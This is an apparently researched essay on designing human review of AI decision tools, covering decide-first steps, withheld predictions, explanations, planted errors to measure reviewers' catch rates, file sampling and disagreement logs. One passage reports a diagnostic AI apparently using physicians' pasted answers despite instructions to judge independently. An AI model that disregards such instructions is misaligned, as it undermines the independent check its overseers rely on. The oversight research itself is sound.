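Researchers call this kind of design cognitive forcing, because it interrupts the habit of accepting whatever is on the screen. In experiments around 2021, it reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. But the most effective designs were often the ones people found most frustrating, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

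Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. None of the three forcing designs tested reduced the bias from AI recommendations. The designs did worst with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need them most.

The best trial with professionals found no gain in accuracy from having them decide before consulting the AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. 43 physicians had to write down their own assessment before consulting the AI, and 27 could use it from the start. The first group averaged 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion, while the second group averaged 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be chance, but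 the second group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

This counts against decide-first design where the tool is very good, as this one was, scoring 87% by itself. The trial is weaker evidence on catching errors, because nobody planted any. The procedure was also flawed. Physicians pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case, and the researchers saw signs that it used them despite instructions to analyse the case independently. An employer could avoid this by having the tool save its output before it receives the worker's answer.

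In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on their own, then saw an AI's ratings and could revise theirs. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the AI's ratings by at least two points on a five-point scale. Participants disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings.

In a study by Dong and colleagues, experts who recorded their own ratings before seeing the AI's seldom changed them, whether the AI was right (17% of the time) or wrong (21%). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without revising their rating. But someone who has already recorded a sound rating is right not to change it when the AI's is wrong. Because people tend to stick with what they wrote, a decide-first step may protect a decision even when the worker fails to spot the tool's error, though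 workers will sometimes stick with their own mistakes too. The study had no group that saw the AI's ratings first, so we can't tell from it how much the order mattered.

### Withholding outputs that are likely to mislead

A developer can also have the tool withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who treat patients in hospital for severe breathing trouble. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. Some clinicians saw every prediction. Others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction.

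| On the predictions marked for withholding | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the AI's output eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. When the AI showed nothing about pneumonia, clinicians may have assumed the patient didn't have it, although they had all ticked a box confirming that a missing output didn't mean this. For pneumonia, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before did about as well as they did without AI, but they were also more often physicians, so that experience may not be the reason.

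Hiding all of the tool's output on a doubtful case might work better than hiding part of it. Jabbour and colleagues mention an earlier wildlife conservation experiment in which hiding all of the output reduced the harm from wrong predictions.

The trial favoured the design because the researchers knew which predictions were wrong and withheld all of them. A real tool has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, and workers would still see every wrong prediction to which it assigned high confidence.

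When an AI tool gives no advice on some decisions, this also affects how people treat the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a personal finance experiment in which an AI gave only good advice but skipped some decisions at random. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of its advice than similar people who got advice every time, while people who didn't consider themselves experts tended to accept less. Accepting more helps if the advice is good, but if some of it is wrong, confident workers might let more errors through.

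### Explanations that make checking quicker

Many tools explain their outputs to help people spot bad reasoning. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong outputs only when checking took less effort than solving the task from scratch. Suppose the draft letter says that a claimant earns too much. A paragraph explaining the income rules doesn't make checking easier if the caseworker still has to search the file for the payslip. A link to the payslip, with the figure highlighted, lets her check in seconds.

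An explanation that merely sounds sensible can do harm. *AI Watchdog* also cites evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. In an earlier trial by Jabbour's group, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. In the first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They got 37% right alone, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, although it did not improve their accuracy.

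Two further studies compared types of support using an AI that was wrong on four questions in ten. The catch rate here is the share of questions the AI got wrong that people still answered correctly.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Visual puzzles: catch rate | Visual puzzles: false override rate | Verbal logic: catch rate | Verbal logic: false override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation by an AI | 16% | 16% | 48% | 11% |
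| Probability of each possible answer | 38% | 24% | 35% | 45% |

On the logic questions, explanations helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. People who saw only the AI's answer caught 28% of the errors. On the puzzles, people caught fewer errors with explanations than with any other support tested, though with 20 people in each group the differences could be chance. The explanations and probabilities for the puzzles also came from different AI models. Still, the contrast makes sense, because a reader can check a verbal argument line by line but has to check a description of a pattern against the picture.

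Support that works for one task may not work for another, so an employer would have to test each combination of support and task, and probably test again when the developer updates the model.

A tool can also adjust its support to how much each user trusts it. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan, 2025), an AI gave reasons for its answer when users trusted it too little, and reasons against it when they trusted it too much. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% among laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. At work, such a tool would have to record how much each employee trusts it, and some employers would probably want to see those records.

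Explaining why the AI's choice is better than the one a person would probably have made may also help with deskilling. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked 628 people to recommend exercises to others. Some saw these contrastive explanations, and others saw ordinary explanations of the AI's choice. Those who saw the contrastive explanations became better at the task without AI, and their decisions with it were no less accurate. Asking people for their own answer first, and contrasting the AI's choice with that, produced similar learning but left them feeling less competent. The experiment measured only short-term learning.

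### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

None of these designs lets an employer measure how many errors its staff catch. To measure that, someone has to put known errors into the work. Airport software already does this by adding images of guns or explosives to X-rays of real bags, and it notifies the screener straight afterwards that the threat was fake. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, US screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must have more training.

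Airports plant fake threats because real ones are rare. People search less thoroughly for things they hardly ever find, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports lower detection rates when 2% of bags contain a target than when half do. The fakes make threats more common and give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works, since GAO, the US Congress's audit office, left the screeners' scores out of its public report because of their sensitivity and doubts about the data.

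In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to build small software features with an AI coding agent. The researchers planted faults, so the agent sometimes delivered code that passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). When they missed it, they rated their certainty at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

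The catch rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. An employer that plants easy errors will therefore overestimate how well its workers catch errors, so the planted errors should resemble the ones the tool makes, including the subtle ones.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a task where the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came between them. The numbers are small, but if the pattern is real, a planted error every few months won't keep anyone alert. Feedback looks more promising. The catch rate rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw how their first three solutions had done, though practice may explain part of the increase.

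An employer also needs a fair number of planted errors before it can judge anyone. If a reviewer's true catch rate is *d*, the typical error in an estimate based on *n* planted errors is

√(*d*(1 − *d*)/*n*)

If a reviewer catches 60% of errors, the standard error of their measured catch rate is about 15 percentage points with 10 planted errors and 5 points with 100. Ten planted errors are enough to show that a whole department catches almost nothing, but not to rank its members.

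Planted errors take up reviewers' time, and the system has to remove any that reviewers miss before they reach a real claimant. The employer also has to measure the false override rate, because otherwise reviewers could score well by objecting to everything.

The idea is spreading beyond airports. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies developing the most advanced AI report the share of deliberately planted flaws that both their AI monitors and their human reviewers miss. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests a warning sign that is easier to check, arguing that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't really reviewing it. That inference is fair after thousands of outputs but not after a few. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time, even a perfect reviewer has an 82% chance of finding nothing to correct in 20 outputs.

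### What overseers asked for

In 2025 workshops by Faas and colleagues, the 12 participants found it frustrating to check every AI-graded answer, then designed paper versions of the screen they would have wanted. They asked for a clear explanation of their role, insight into where the AI was weak, a way to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other people doing the same job.

Some of the participants' ideas were meant to help reviewers resist the urge to redo everything. Two of the four groups deliberately left out an accept-or-reject choice for each answer, and one separated finding errors from fixing them. Every group wanted to sort or filter the answers so they could concentrate on the important ones. One participant had looked for students who might fail because of an AI error, and had a better time than the rest of the group. Another group wanted a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd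 answers, which might help reviewers learn from each other where the tool goes wrong.

Other requests could weaken oversight. Two groups wanted the AI to seem more like a person, which Faas and colleagues warn may increase bias. Participants also talked about picking the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. Reviewers' preferences are therefore a good source of ideas for screen design, but somebody has to set rules for which cases reviewers check.

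### Choosing which files to check

Suppose a claims reviewer has 480 minutes a day, with no meetings or breaks, and needs 6 minutes to judge a file independently. At 60 files a day, she can judge every one and have two hours left. At 120 files, she can't. If she gives every other file a 1-minute look, the number *x* that she can judge independently is given by

6*x* + 1(120 − *x*) = 480, so *x* = 72

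The other 48 get only a quick look. How should she, or her employer, choose the 72?

It makes sense to start with the files the tool marks as least certain. Suppose it marks 40 of a day's 120 files as uncertain and gets 20% of them wrong, compared with 2.5% of the other 80. That makes 10 wrong files a day, 8 of them among the 40. Suppose also that independent judgement catches 60% of errors and a quick look catches 10%. If 72 files are judged independently and the rest get a quick look, choosing the 72 at random would catch 4 errors a day on average. Choosing all 40 uncertain files and a random 32 of the others would catch 5.4.

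Some of those 32 places should go to files where a mistake would do the most harm, such as refusals of expensive treatment. If she gives 12 places to these files, she has 20 left to fill at random from the remaining 68.

The random files test the assumption behind the rest of the selection, that the tool reliably flags the cases it is uncertain about. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) notes that a reviewer sees the tool's errors only on decisions that somebody audits. In 20 working days, she judges 400 random files. If 2.5% are wrong, she should find about 6 of the 10 errors. If an update raises the error rate on these files to 10%, she should find about 24, and the employer will know that something has changed. If she judged only uncertain and high-stakes files, her quick looks would be the only warning.

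Planted errors improve this estimate. If she catches 60% of them, the employer can divide the 6 real errors she found by 0.6 and estimate that there were about 10. A computer should choose the random files so that she can't pick the easy ones. She should also judge them before seeing the tool's answer, because people who see a wrong answer first often adopt it.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight in public services depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not just on how competent the reviewers are. But a rule for selecting outputs doesn't give reviewers more time. With 140 files, the reviewer could judge only 68 independently, because the extra quick looks take time away from full reviews.

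### Recording disagreement

People often doubt an output and accept it anyway. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. A caseworker could record some of that doubt in a log by marking a draft as doubtful, whether or not she changed it. The note would go to someone other than her manager, such as the team responsible for the tool.

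*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes an arrangement like this for a tool that assesses job applicants. The people who oversee individual assessments can ignore the AI, and they report problems to two other groups, one watching the system as a whole and one responsible for compliance. Either group can stop the part of the system that evaluates applicants. No published trial seems to have tested whether such a log reduces errors.

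The planted-error results from Dong and colleagues allow a rough guess at what a log of reviewers' doubts would contain. Suppose a tool is wrong on 50 of 1,000 outputs, and reviewers mark 44% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones as doubtful. The log then has 117 entries, of which 22 are real errors. The team responsible for the tool can find nearly half of the errors by reading 117 cases instead of 1,000. But the other 95 entries, about four in five, are mistaken. A manager who read the log as a record of staff performance would conclude that the reviewers are usually wrong, and the reviewers would soon learn to stop recording their doubts.

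In some logs, workers must give a reason only when they disagree with the tool, which makes agreeing quicker. In the trial by Beck and colleagues, requiring extra typing for each objection made people object less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a reason for agreement too, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. This removes the incentive to agree, but at 20 seconds a file, the claims reviewer would spend 40 minutes a day typing reasons and could judge only 64 files independently instead of 72.

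### What the employer has to supply

All these designs mainly affect whether a worker notices an error. She also has to act on it. If *n* is the share of errors she notices and *a* is the share of those that she corrects, then

catch rate = *n* × *a*

Suppose a worker notices 40% of an AI tool's errors but corrects only a quarter of the ones she notices, or 10% of the total, because her employer penalises overrides. A redesign that doubles the share she notices would raise the share she corrects to 20% if the penalty stays. Removing the penalty without changing the tool would raise it to 40% if she then corrects every error she notices. An override button would have done little to help NaviHealth's coordinators while they had a target for agreeing with the tool's forecast.

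Experiments also suggest that rewards matter, whatever the design of the tool's interface. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 853 people answered questions without being able to choose whether they received AI advice. Paying for accuracy made those who received advice more likely to override it, and they got more answers right.

Employers therefore have to supply conditions that a developer can't build into the tool. Reviewers need enough time for each case. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that if a competent reviewer can't decide in the time available, the organisation should let the machine act within preset limits instead of sending the case to a person. Reviewers also need authority to change an output without asking someone who hasn't read the file, and regular practice at doing the work without the tool.

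Protection is the hardest to guarantee because most of these designs produce data about the worker. Managers can use a disagreement log as evidence that she is difficult, and her catch rate as a reason to dismiss her. An employer could keep names out of the reports that managers see, but in a team of four everyone will know who wrote what. Monitoring software that treats time without typing as idleness would also mark down the more careful reviewers. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who found the hidden fault spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it.

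*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control without providing it. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently, and whether they were able to change outcomes.

### Whether the extra steps survive

An employer might object that these designs slow work down and that people will find ways around them. There is some evidence for both. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, deciding first took about a minute longer per case, though the difference could be due to chance. Six of the 43 physicians in that group didn't follow the procedure on every case. Some, for example, pasted in the patient's details without their own answers. Excluding those six, the extra time was 92 seconds, or about 15%. Since some physicians skipped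 steps in a one-hour study with a facilitator present, professionals will probably skip more of them in everyday work.

Workers can also comply without thinking. A caseworker who must enter a judgement before seeing the draft could enter "eligible" every time, much as MedTech Corp's staff typed junk queries. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using the AI's results because they found it too demanding to reconcile them with their own readings. And an employer with a backlog can switch off the extra step.

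The objection is a good reason to use friction sparingly. The claims reviewer could decide first on her 72 files and skip that step on the other 48. Random files and planted errors would also expose anyone who was entering decisions without really reviewing the files, because a person who enters "eligible" every time will miss every planted ineligible case.

It is less clear whether any of these designs still works after a year. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using it. They propose giving the tool to different people at different times and later taking it away from some of them. An employer could stagger the introduction of a decide-first step in the same way, and use planted errors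 to compare staff who have just started using it with staff who have used it for months.
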